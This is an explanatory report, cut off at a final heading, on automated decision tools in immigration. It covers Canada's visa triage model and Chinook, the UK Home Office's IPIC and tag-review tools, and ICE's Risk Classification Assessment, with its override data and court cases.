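IRCC's 2022 briefing said that the sample of Tier 1 files helped ensure the system was fair and working as intended, but did not report the results. The impact assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but notes that many of these are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often officers refuse a sampled file or overturn the software's approval.

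Applicants also can't tell from the 87% figure how much sooner they will get a visa. If an officer takes half an hour to read Mei's file for eligibility, the tool saves about 26 minutes, and she could still wait weeks for someone to check her admissibility. The Auditor General looked at a related tool for the spouses of people living in Canada, and Tao reads the 2023 audit as showing only a minor difference in processing times between automated and manual eligibility decisions. The tool may still help everyone by freeing officers for other files, but that benefit wouldn't appear in a comparison between the two groups.

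### Whether missing the fast group leads to refusal

Critics worry most about people whom the software does not approve. Meurrens Law suggests that an officer who knows a file's tier may be swayed by it, and might assume that an application the software did not find routine must have something wrong with it. In its response to the work permit review, IRCC acknowledged that officers could refuse such applications at a higher rate after the tool's introduction.

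The department replies that it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It also hides the rules from officers, so they see no warning about an applicant and must find any reason to refuse in the application itself. Many people outside Tier 1 should succeed. If officers typically refused 40% of past files in China's Tier 3, they approved 60% of even the most complex group.

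A higher refusal rate among the remaining files would not by itself show that applicants were being treated more harshly. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and officers working without software would refuse 3,000 of them, or 30%. The software puts 4,000 files in Tier 1, of which officers would have refused only 40. It approves 3,600 and sends the other 400 to officers as a quality check. Officers now have 6,400 files to assess in full. If they judge each one exactly as before, they will refuse about 2,964, or 46%. The rate rises by about half because the software has already approved many of the easy files.

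But officers who refuse nearly half of the files they read may come to expect problems, and training may do little to change an expectation formed from experience. IRCC could use the sample to test this. In this example, officers should refuse about four of the 400 routine files. If they refused 20, that would suggest either that the model's rules had become unreliable or that officers judged files in the slower pile more severely. IRCC could find out which by having other officers assess the same files without knowing which pile they came from. The precautions in its reply are sensible, but it has not yet published such results to show whether they work.

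The model may also have learned officers' past bias against applicants from some countries. Bellissimo cites a 2021 report on staff focus groups in which employees described colleagues calling certain African countries "the dirty 30". The software can't refuse these applicants, but it could reproduce the bias by leaving more of them out of the fast group. The impact assessment discusses tests for gender bias but, according to Das and colleagues, doesn't substantially address nationality or financial means.

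Although software may not refuse an application, IRCC does use it to help select applications for further verification. Its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, launched in 2023, uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed abuse, such as forged documents. IRCC then looks for these patterns in new applications to choose which ones to verify. IRCC says that it doesn't show the tool's results directly to the officers deciding individual applications, and that a separate verification step guards against refusals based on a flag alone.

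### What applicants understood

Das and colleagues compared the official account of the system with what applicants wrote about it. They analysed how the impact assessment and the 2018 peer review described office procedures, officers' discretion and the algorithm. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums in September 2025. Software sorted the posts into 42 groups by subject, and the researchers read those in the three groups specifically about visitor visas.

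They describe three mismatches, which they call asymmetries:

- The epistemic asymmetry concerns knowledge. Government reviewers can follow the decision tree, but applicants have to guess what officers want. One person wrote about a friend whom Canada had refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. The friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the writer asked whether that was not enough.
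- The jurisdictional asymmetry concerns where people apply from. The official documents describe uniform rules, while applicants wondered whether their passport, their visa office or an American visa would affect the result.
- The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns waiting and its effect on families. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. IRCC had refused them once, and she feared that another refusal would harm their future chances. The impact assessment treats such effects as reversible, but a later visa can't bring her parents to the birth.

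The three groups made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. The researchers don't present the posts as representative, and people with a quick approval have less reason to ask strangers for help. The researchers had no access to the applicants' files, so they couldn't tell which tier anyone had been in or whether the software had affected the outcome. Applicants rarely mentioned an algorithm. The posts are better evidence of how poorly people understand refusals, which officers write, than of any fault in the sorting.

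### Chinook

Many officers prepare those refusals with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC introduced in 2018 and extended to all its offices in July 2019. It copies details from many applications into one spreadsheet, so an officer can compare them on one screen and complete some steps in batches. It also offers standard refusal reasons, which the officer can edit. Chinook does not sort files into tiers or approve eligibility, and IRCC insists that it contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions.

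Officers don't see the triage software's analysis, but Chinook affects what they see of the application itself. Suppose Mei's neighbour Jun has modest savings and a letter from his employer promising to hold his job. An officer who reads only the spreadsheet row may see the savings but not the letter. When officers open Chinook, a message warns them that it does not replace reading the documents, and that they should write their own note if the standard reasons don't fit. An officer with hundreds of files can ignore both warnings and still produce a refusal that looks complete.

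IRCC argues that Chinook falls outside the Directive because it only displays information. According to Tao, the Treasury Board told IRCC that adding risk flags to one of Chinook's modules might amount to automated decision-making. IRCC offered to assess the tool anyway. Tao reports that IRCC had not published the assessment by August 2025 and that internal documents recorded some concern about early data suggesting a difference in outcomes. Those data don't establish that Chinook caused the difference, but they are a good reason to finish the assessment.

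### The Federal Court cases

Applicants can ask the Federal Court to decide whether the process behind a refusal was fair and the decision reasonable.

The best-known challenge to IRCC's software is *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, had applied for an entrepreneur's work permit, and an officer refused it because of deficiencies in the business plan. His lawyer argued that the use of Chinook had made the decision unfair and unreasonable. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. But he held that the court must judge the decision and the record, whether or not the officer had used AI, because doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance."

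It was a poor case for testing the technology because, as Tao notes, it is uncertain whether the officer used Chinook, and Brown did not define artificial intelligence. The same lawyer brought most of the similar cases that followed, with nearly identical arguments and little evidence. In *Jamali* (2023), Justice Little said it was speculative to claim that Chinook lacked human input and effective oversight. According to Meurrens Law, Justice Aylen held in *Luk* (2024) that using algorithms or artificial intelligence to process an application does not in itself breach procedural fairness.

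An obvious advantage of Brown's approach is that a refusal's lawfulness depends on its reasoning, regardless of who or what helped to write it. The approach works less well when the record is incomplete. IRCC deletes Chinook's spreadsheets and officers' working notes daily, and they do not form part of the permanent case file. Canadian courts also presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. If the officer never opened the letter from Jun's employer, the best proof of that may have been deleted before Jun received the refusal. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicant alleged a link between Chinook's risk indicators and the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, but the court found that the indicators were not relevant to that application.

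Applicants now receive more of the officer's reasoning. On 30 July 2025, IRCC began attaching officers' decision notes to some refusal letters. Previously, applicants often received only a standard letter and had to request the notes under access to information law, which could take a long time. Jun could learn from the notes that the officer doubted his ties to China, but not whether the officer used Chinook or how the software sorted his file. If the notes contain only a standard paragraph, receiving them sooner doesn't make them more informative.

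### The 2026 AI Strategy

IRCC's software had assessed more than seven million applications across its programs since 2017, according to Immigration News Canada's report on the department's 2026 AI Strategy. The IRCC briefing says the strategy formalises the existing approach. Software is still not allowed to refuse an application or recommend refusal, and staff are not allowed to use generative AI such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. The department is exploring further uses of AI in customer service and against fraud.

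The briefing is less clear about what already counts as AI. It defines "intelligent automation" as using AI for learning and decision-making, and states that IRCC does not use it. Yet the visitor visa model learned its rules from past files, and it decides that some people are eligible. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists the same system as using AI. IRCC may mean that the model can't change its own rules once it is in use. The briefing also mentions generative AI that writes summaries, but doesn't say whether any of them summarise applications. That would matter because an officer who relies on a summary can miss whatever it omits, as the use of Chinook has shown.

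The promise never to automate refusals is department policy. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act allows electronic systems to make decisions, and Parliament passed it in 2015 without debating AI. Bellissimo points out that the provisions set no limits on that power and wants Parliament to add some. Under the current Act, a future minister would not obviously need a new law to let software refuse visas. The Directive would require a human decision-maker only if the department rated its own system at level III or above.

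## The Home Office's IPIC tool: accepting or rejecting a recommendation

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. The tool searches the records of people who may have no right to be in the UK and picks out those who seem ready for a particular step, such as preparation for removal. It then shows a caseworker a recommendation, which the caseworker can accept or reject. Canada, by contrast, hides its software's analysis from the officers who decide visa applications.

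The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016 with three sets of business rules and has added more since 2019. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from redacted training manuals released to Privacy International, a London campaign group, in October 2024. The group analysed them in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator (ICO).

### How a case reaches a caseworker

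Suppose that Dario, an invented Brazilian, has overstayed his visa and must report to a Home Office centre in Leeds every month. His record goes through four steps:

1. The Home Office collects live cases in a database called TRAM.
2. A business rule includes or excludes cases according to set conditions. The Home Office has redacted the real conditions, but a rule might select people who have a valid passport on file and no open claim to stay.
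3. A member of staff with manager access sets up a working group for one kind of action and can add filters, such as nationality, age or reporting date. The software puts the matching cases in order.
4. A caseworker in the group opens Dario's case and accepts or rejects the recommendation. Under most of the rules the caseworker can also put it on hold.

IPIC uses 17 kinds of data, including addresses, travel documents, past detention, criminal offences, associations with other people and data from electronic tags. The data also include markers for mental illness and suicide attempts. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether such a marker takes someone off the list, moves them down it or only appears on the caseworker's screen.

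The filters can matter as much as the rules. The Home Office described in its equality assessment using them to find people for charter flights. If it had a charter flight to Brazil, Dario could move to the top of the list even though nothing in his case had changed.

The Home Office won't say exactly which actions IPIC recommends. Privacy International pieced together this account from the manuals, published policies and inspection reports:

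| Business rules | Action that IPIC recommends |
|---|---|
| Returns preparation | Preparing someone for removal from the UK |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme cases | Redacted, but probably related to detention or removal |
| Digital reporting | Moving someone to digital reporting |
| Reporting centres | Voluntary departure, emergency travel documents or detention when the person reports |
| Tracing | One redacted action against people who have absconded |
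| Sanctions | Sharing someone's details with other public bodies, such as the health service or DWP |

The last group can lead to a denial of services. A hospital may charge the person for treatment, or DWP may stop their benefits, but those bodies make the decision themselves. The Home Office suspended these sanctions in April 2018 after the Windrush scandal, in which it had wrongly treated long-settled Commonwealth citizens as illegal immigrants. It brought them back three months later with added safeguards. By January 2020 it was sharing data in bulk only on people born after 1 January 1989, because it was confident that records would show when they had arrived.

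### What the caseworker sees and does

The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a guide for staff at reporting centres, describes each screen in turn. The caseworker chooses a region, one or more actions and a range of reporting dates, then works down the resulting list. Each case has a page of personal details, including nationality, gender and whether there is a Red Notice (an international police alert). According to Privacy International, other tabs cover documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability.

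Suppose Dario's lawyer files a human rights claim on Monday. An official mentions it in the notes on Atlas, the Home Office's case management system, but nobody enters it as a barrier to removal. On Tuesday IPIC recommends detaining Dario when he next reports. A caseworker who checks only the barriers tab, and not the notes, will miss the claim and find no reason to object.

The guide tells staff to check Atlas or its predecessor, especially the notes, before they decide. Privacy International overlooks this when it writes that the materials for reporting centres contain no explicit instruction to review the data. Its broader criticism is stronger, because the guide says little about how to judge whether an action is appropriate.

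Accepting and rejecting then involve different work:

| Stage | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Review the data in IPIC and the case management system | The same |
| Reason required in IPIC | None | At least one ticked reason |
| Written explanation | None | Required if the caseworker ticks "reason not listed", otherwise "desirable" |
| Afterwards | Book the action on Atlas | Record any updates on Atlas |
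| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days |

Privacy International's earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting the tool's recommendations. It points out that they must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to reverse a rejection. The first point is slightly overstated, since ticking a box is usually enough of an explanation.

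### Whether the extra effort changes decisions

The rejection form adds little work. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 recommendations in a day, six of them wrong. If a proper check takes five minutes and the form takes one, she will spend five hours on checks and six minutes on forms. Skipping the checks would save her far more time than avoiding the forms. IPIC makes it easier to skip a check when accepting a recommendation, because she can accept the recommendation in Dario's case without looking at the case, but needs a reason to reject it.

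However, accepting a case creates more work later, because the caseworker has to book Dario's detention on Atlas. That step gives her another chance to notice the claim. A caseworker who wanted to avoid work might even prefer to tick a box and reject the case. The manuals show that accepting and rejecting take different amounts of effort, but not which takes more overall or whether the difference affects what staff do.

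The Home Office should find it easy to count how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations, because IPIC already produces reports on all activity under each set of rules over periods of up to six months. But an acceptance rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose caseworkers accept 95 of 100 recommendations, and experienced colleagues then check the same files without seeing the first answers. If the colleagues agree with 94 of those acceptances, the rate reflects good rules. If they agree with only 80, caseworkers have accepted 15 bad recommendations.

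Timing data would help to explain such a result. A caseworker who accepts most cases within 20 seconds can't have read the notes on Atlas, and the system's logs might show whether she opened the record. The most direct test would be to require a reason for acceptances as well as rejections, but only for half the caseworkers, chosen at random. If that half then rejected more recommendations, and the extra rejections proved correct, the original design had been causing errors.

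The missing reasons for accepting recommendations matter even if caseworkers are careful. According to the Home Office's manuals, staff give reasons for rejections to help identify faults in the rules or the data. But if Dario later challenges his detention, IPIC's record will show that a caseworker agreed with the recommendation but not why.

For the sanctions rules, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, and can reverse either. They must also alert the business rules team if "too many cases have been rejected", which could indicate a faulty rule. Privacy International mentions no similar instruction for a run of acceptances, which could indicate rubber-stamping.

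### The Home Office's defence

In evidence quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC applies written rules and is "not trained". The tool suggests the next action to consider, so staff don't have to search for it. The department says a person reviews every recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant. It encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year.

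The Home Office says it does not use IPIC for applications to enter or stay in the UK, or for decisions to order removal, grant immigration bail or set bail conditions. It says it uses the tool to choose which cases a caseworker should deal with first.

Much of this is consistent with the manuals. The guide for reporting centres confirms that staff must book the action separately, so IPIC can't detain Dario by itself. In Baum and Laux's terms, the caseworker is a gate. The Home Office also can't act on every case at once, so it needs some way to choose among them.

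The description of IPIC as a way of ordering work is incomplete. A 2021 contract to expand the tool defined its "interventions" as tasks performed against a person "to facilitate removal from the UK". A recommendation to detain someone at their next appointment suggests what the caseworker should do, as well as whose file to open. Even without targets for accepting recommendations, caseworkers may face other pressures to accept them, such as a backlog or a target for removals.

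### Privacy International's complaint

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025. It concedes that IPIC does not, strictly speaking, order removals or set bail conditions, but argues that the recommendations lead to such decisions and that data protection law should therefore apply to them in full. It alleges that the Home Office has no clear legal basis for this use of the data, collects more than it needs, reuses it for incompatible purposes and keeps some of it too long. It also alleges that the Home Office has not properly assessed the risks or told people what it does with their data.

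The group also argues that human review may be so limited in some cases that the decisions are solely automated. The UK has since replaced the article this argument relies on, but the new law also depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The manuals describe the checks available to caseworkers, but they can't settle that question alone because it depends largely on which checks caseworkers actually make.

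The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International says the department's own impact assessment accepts that it does. Applying written rules can also count as profiling, and a rule that uses Dario's offences and reporting record to judge whether he is suitable for detention would seem to qualify.

### The tool for reviewing GPS tags

The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office introduced in November 2022 for people it must consider tagging because they face deportation, mainly foreign nationals with criminal convictions. Policy requires a review of each tag every three months. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, and says it was using the tool in every case at that time.

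Suppose that a man named Goran, who served six years in prison, wears an ankle tag. At his review, a caseworker enters his reference number and the software fills in his personal details, his sentence and a harm score out of 600. A score of 400 or more typically means at least 12 months on an ankle tag followed by 30 months with a "non-fitted device", a handheld tracker on which he must scan his fingerprint several times a day.

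The caseworker then answers questions about Goran's health, any missed appointments or uncharged batteries, and whether his removal is imminent. The tool produces a red recommendation to keep the ankle tag or a green one to move him to the handheld device.

IPIC cannot recommend ending the monitoring, although Home Office policy requires caseworkers to consider whether it is still needed. A caseworker could in principle conclude without the tool that monitoring should end, but the training materials don't explain how, and the disclosed forms cover only keeping or changing a device. The tool also drafts the reasoning. If it recommends the handheld device, its standard text refers to the agreed principles for assessing harm and then continues "I have decided it is proportionate", before the caseworker has decided anything. This makes rubber-stamping hard to detect, because a hurried review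 can produce the same paragraph as a careful one.

A caseworker can reject the recommendation or edit the form, and an authorising officer must approve a move to the handheld device. Caseworkers also check whether Goran has served the minimum period, but Privacy International found no sign that anyone reviews the harm score that determines its length.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International disputes this, citing a Home Office letter from May 2024 that describes a support tool's role in one man's review. The letter is weaker evidence than the group suggests, because the date of the review is redacted and the review may have taken place before the tool was withdrawn. The group also points to the January 2025 bail policy, which still states that decision-makers "may have access" to such a tool.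 That wording could be outdated, or the Home Office could have a replacement.

### A year of information requests

The public first learned of IPIC from an immigration inspector's report in 2021. The Public Law Project asked for details that November and received heavily redacted documents. Privacy International made its own request on 18 October 2023. The Home Office refused to release the manuals and upheld most of its refusal in an internal review five months later. It changed its position only after Privacy International complained to the ICO, which had to issue a formal notice to get a response from the department. On 1 October 2024 the Home Office released the redacted manuals and a fuller version of its impact assessment.

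Privacy International wanted the remaining redactions lifted. The Home Office argued that people who knew how it ranked cases could make theirs rank low, or could work out which groups it planned to target. Privacy International replied that knowing what the system recommends would not be enough to manipulate it, because people would also need to know how much each factor counted and be able to change those factors.

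Each side has a point. Dario can't change his nationality, but if he learned that the Home Office was selecting Brazilians who report in Leeds, he might stop reporting. That risk is a good reason to keep current filters secret, but a much weaker reason to conceal that one set of rules recommends detention and another recommends digital reporting.

On 11 November 2024 the ICO ruled in favour of the Home Office. It had read the withheld material and decided that publication would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. It also accepted that IPIC makes no automated decisions and does no profiling. But it was ruling under freedom of information law, and it treated the group's data protection arguments as largely a separate matter. It didn't examine how caseworkers review recommendations or whether the hidden rules match the law.

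As a result, only the Home Office and the regulator have been able to read the rules in full. After Robodebt, the Australian royal commission recommended making such rules available to independent experts. The Home Office could do this without revealing to the public which nationality it plans to put on the next removal flight.

### What people are told

Nobody tells Dario that IPIC has selected him. In its general privacy notice, the Home Office says that its processing may involve "degrees of automation" and that a trained officer or caseworker always takes complex or adverse decisions. Neither that notice nor the policies on the enforcement actions that IPIC recommends mention the tool. People with tags received a notice stating that no automated decision-making was involved in any review. The Home Office could defend that statement as literally true, but people reading it would not guess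 that software had scored them and recommended the outcome.

The Home Office could tell people more about their own cases without publishing its rules. IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years, and staff can look up what it recommended for a person and how a colleague responded. The ICO noted that anyone can ask for the data an organisation holds about them. The law firm Duncan Lewis found references to IPIC in files its clients had obtained this way. But Dario would have to know about this right and recognise the name IPIC if it appeared in his file.

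In early 2024, the regulator, the ICO (2024), had already issued the Home Office an enforcement notice and a warning over a related scheme, a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 people who had arrived in the UK without authorisation. According to the *Enforcement Notice* (2024), the department hadn't shown why less intrusive methods would not work, and its privacy notices didn't demonstrate that it met the minimum legal standard for transparency.

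### The regulator's inquiry and the Open Rights Group report

When Privacy International filed its complaint, Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the two tools. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. In November, an ICO spokesperson said only that the regulator was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*.

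That comment accompanied a reprimand over a different system, Helios, which border officers use to search watchlists. The Home Office launched Helios in October 2024 without an effective way for staff to report wrong data, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form a year later. By March 2026, staff had used the form to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

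The reprimand illustrates a limit of the caseworker's check, though it doesn't show that IPIC's data are wrong. IPIC and the caseworker who checks its recommendation both rely on Home Office records. If Atlas wrongly shows that Dario's permission to stay has expired, the caseworker's records will match IPIC's, and even a conscientious caseworker may accept the recommendation. Privacy International notes that the department has already listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

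On 27 October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, published *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a wider study of technology in the immigration system. Chiusi describes IPIC as opaque and groups it with tools that estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews and flag possible sham marriages. Chiusi says that officials routinely cite national security to refuse information requests, and calls for stronger freedom of information laws, strict regulation of high-risk systems before use and a public register of government AI tools. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions, and that it regularly evaluates its tools and plans to publish updated results.

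A register limited to AI might leave out IPIC, because the Home Office could argue that a tool that follows written rules is not AI. IPIC could fall outside a new AI law for the same reason, unless lawmakers defined the systems it covers by what they do to people, as Canada's Directive does.

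## Immigration detention in the United States: the Risk Classification Assessment

In 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain. It scored each person for danger and likelihood of flight and recommended detention or release. A supervisor could override the recommendation, much as Home Office caseworkers can reject what the IPIC tool recommends. In 2015 ICE removed the software's option to recommend bond, a deposit that lets someone leave detention while their case continues. In June 2017 it removed the option to recommend release.

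### What ICE wanted from the tool

Immigration detention is a civil measure, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from absconding or endangering others during deportation proceedings. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) traces the tool to a 2009 ICE study, the Schriro Report, which recommended assessing each person for those risks. ICE piloted the software in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013.

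Officials promised consistent, transparent decisions and better protection for people who were ill, pregnant or caring for children. Advocates hoped ICE would detain fewer people. These aims could conflict, because an agency can make its decisions consistent by detaining everyone.

### How points became a recommendation

Evans and Koulish (2020) published the scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* after years of information requests and a lawsuit. Victor, a hypothetical roofer from Guatemala, crossed the border without permission in 2005 and lives in Queens with his wife and daughter. ICE arrests him after police stop him for driving without a licence.

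An officer first asks Victor about illness, disability and other vulnerabilities. The software then checks whether the law requires his detention, as it does for people with certain convictions and many recent border crossers. It doesn't, so his scores determine the recommendation. Under the first version of the rules, the driving offence adds two points for danger and a conviction for the same offence two years ago adds two more, for a total of four, which is still low. For flight risk, he loses one point for living with his family, one for a settled address, two for his daughter's US citizenship and one for having a lawyer. His total of −5 is just low enough to count as low risk.

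The software combined the two levels as follows:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| High flight risk | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

The software would therefore recommend releasing Victor under supervision. Without a lawyer, he would score −4, a medium flight risk, and the software would leave the decision to a supervisor.

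A supervisor made the final decision in every case. The review screen showed the risk levels and the recommendation, and the supervisor could open the individual answers but didn't have to. Overriding the recommendation required a written justification. If the software had left the choice open, the supervisor could detain or release Victor without giving a justification.

Victor would not see his scores, and neither would his lawyer or the immigration judge who could review his detention if he asked for a hearing. This secrecy made mistakes hard to find. Evans and Koulish discovered that the rules made detention compulsory for anyone facing deportation for violating a protection order, although Congress had not required it for that offence. They think the error may have affected thousands of people.

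### How often supervisors disagreed

The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, examined the first 17 months. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) sets the software's recommendations against the final decisions:

| Recommendation | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released | Total |
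|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 119,674 |
| Detain, bond possible | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 64,892 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 1,558 |
| Supervisor decides | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | 41,971 |

Supervisors overrode 49,861 recommendations, or 21.9% of the 228,095 decisions. In 87% of those overrides, they chose a stricter outcome than the software recommended, usually by refusing bond.

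Part of this apparently strong preference for detention came from a fault in the software's rules. The largest cause of early overrides was expedited removal, a fast procedure for recent border crossers. The software recommended bond for these people, and supervisors changed the recommendation to detention without bond. ICE corrected the rule during 2013. The second cause was drunk driving, where supervisors had more discretion. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with a drunk driving charge, and others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told staff that the tool did not replace local bond policy, so it was unlikely to produce the same result everywhere.

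The software recommended release for fewer than 1% of people. It had made no recommendation for nearly two-thirds of those whom ICE released.

The Inspector General concluded that the tool was slow and did not help ICE decide whom to release. Officers had to complete up to 178 fields, which added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. ICE also didn't check how many people absconded after the software had recommended their release, so nobody could tell whether the supervisors' decisions or the software's recommendations were more accurate.

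The vulnerability questions may have made more difference. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans 2021), a study of 454,891 decisions from 2012 to 2016, found that ICE released 37.5% of people with a recorded vulnerability, compared with about 8% overall. ICE still detained most of them, and the study can't show how many it would have released without the tool.

### Changing the scores to match the decisions

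In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring. It told field offices in a memo that the new scores would bring recommendations closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions supervisors were already making. The override rate fell to 7.6% between January and August. ICE cited this to the Inspector General as evidence of improvement, but added that some overrides were desirable because supervisors had to keep their discretion.

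ICE had adjusted the software to agree with supervisors, so a lower override rate was little evidence that it had become better at judging risk. DHS OIG made much the same objection. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish (2019) also concluded that officers' preferences explained changes to the software.

The new scoring was more lenient in some ways and harsher in others. ICE gave more weight to family and property, and the software began to recommend release for people with a medium flight risk and low danger. But ICE also lowered the limit for low danger from four points to three. Victor's two driving offences now made him a medium danger, so a supervisor could detain him without having to justify overriding a release recommendation.

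In February 2015 ICE rewrote the rules again to follow the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities, which included recent arrivals. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to the flight risk score, and nine points were enough for the highest level. Having a lawyer or a pending appeal no longer counted. The software would again recommend Victor's release, because he had arrived much earlier and minor traffic offences now scored zero. But an asylum seeker who had crossed the border in 2014 would be rated a high flight risk even if she had every reason to attend her hearings.

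An administration may reasonably prioritise recent arrivals for deportation, but that priority doesn't show that they will abscond. A supervisor who saw "high" on the screen might not realise that the rating reflected only a date of entry.

ICE removed the bond recommendation in the same update. Supervisors could still set bond, but the results changed sharply. The first row below uses the Inspector General's figures, and the others come from Koulish and Evans:

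| Period | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | 78.1% | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| January 2014 to early 2015 | 77.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 91.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The missing recommendation probably explains only part of the fall in bonds. ICE was also arresting a different mix of people, and far fewer of those it detained in the last period were eligible for bond. Koulish and Evans may therefore overstate how often supervisors departed from the rules. They calculate that the risk levels justified detention without bond in 66,478 of the last period's 159,911 cases, while supervisors imposed it in 146,374. But more than half of the people in their random sample were in expedited removal or had earlier removal orders, and the software generally recommended detaining them whatever their scores. The American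 Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* summarises research that attributes the tool's failure in most cases to mandatory detention laws.

### Removing the option to release

In June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. DHS told Quartz that the change was meant to align ICE's processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement (*US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*). President Trump had signed the order early that year, and it called for an end to "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool, according to a news report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

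The same news report linked the change to a tripling of detentions of people with no criminal record, to more than 43,000 in 2017. That increase is weak evidence of the software's effect, because the new administration was also arresting more widely. A later article, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, provides better evidence by comparing decisions shortly before and after the change. The change was sudden enough for this comparison to separate its effect from slower trends. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

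Supervisors had the same legal power to release people after the change, so they could have made up for the missing recommendation by overriding the software more often. But they kept following its recommendations to detain almost as closely as before. Some had never been willing to follow its recommendations to release. Before June 2017 they had overridden well over half of those, and almost none of the recommendations to detain. *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that this pattern may reflect officers' lack of independence, and notes that judges in criminal courts override recommendations to detain much more readily.

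Before June 2017, a supervisor who wanted to detain Victor had to justify overriding a recommendation to release him. After that, supervisors no longer had to justify detaining someone like him, but they still had to explain in writing why they released a person against a recommendation to detain. Officials using IPIC must also give reasons for only one of the two answers, but the Home Office kept both answers on the screen.

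ICE's headquarters had therefore changed decisions across the country without taking away any supervisor's formal discretion. Koulish and Evans blame officers more, because their preference for detention had shaped the earlier scoring. The figures support both explanations. Supervisors were stricter than the software from the beginning, but some people were released because the software recommended it, and those releases stopped when ICE removed the recommendation. Restoring it would probably free some low-risk people, though many supervisors would override it again.

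### Velesaca v. Decker

The effect was much larger in New York. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued ICE for records of the tool's use there. In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, brought a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleging that since mid-2017 ICE's New York field office had secretly refused to release almost anyone, including people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee.

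According to Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf*, an analysis of ICE's data found that the New York field office released 30% to 40% of people, with or without bond, in 2013 and 2014, but only 1% to 2% in 2018 and 2019. These rates cover only people whom ICE could legally release, so they aren't directly comparable with the national figures for all decisions. Removing one recommendation halved releases nationally, but it is unlikely to have caused so steep a fall in New York by itself, so the field office's own practice probably contributed.

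ICE denied having such a policy and said its officers used discretion in every case. It also argued that the court could not review the matter because the detainees had not exhausted other remedies and were not challenging a final agency action.

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted the detainees a preliminary injunction. His order of 31 March 2020 required the field office director to stop following the no-release policy and resume the individual assessments of danger and flight risk that the office had made before June 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. It also required ICE to identify everyone affected. A supervisor had signed each file, but this did not persuade the judge that anyone had really considered releasing the person.

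In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to give everyone covered a fair chance of release or bond. The detainees' lawyers returned to court in March 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports their claim that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. The court found ICE in breach of the settlement. Newsday reports that since March 2022 the office had released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, and that the judge found "no meaningful changes were implemented".

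### Detention in 2025 and 2026

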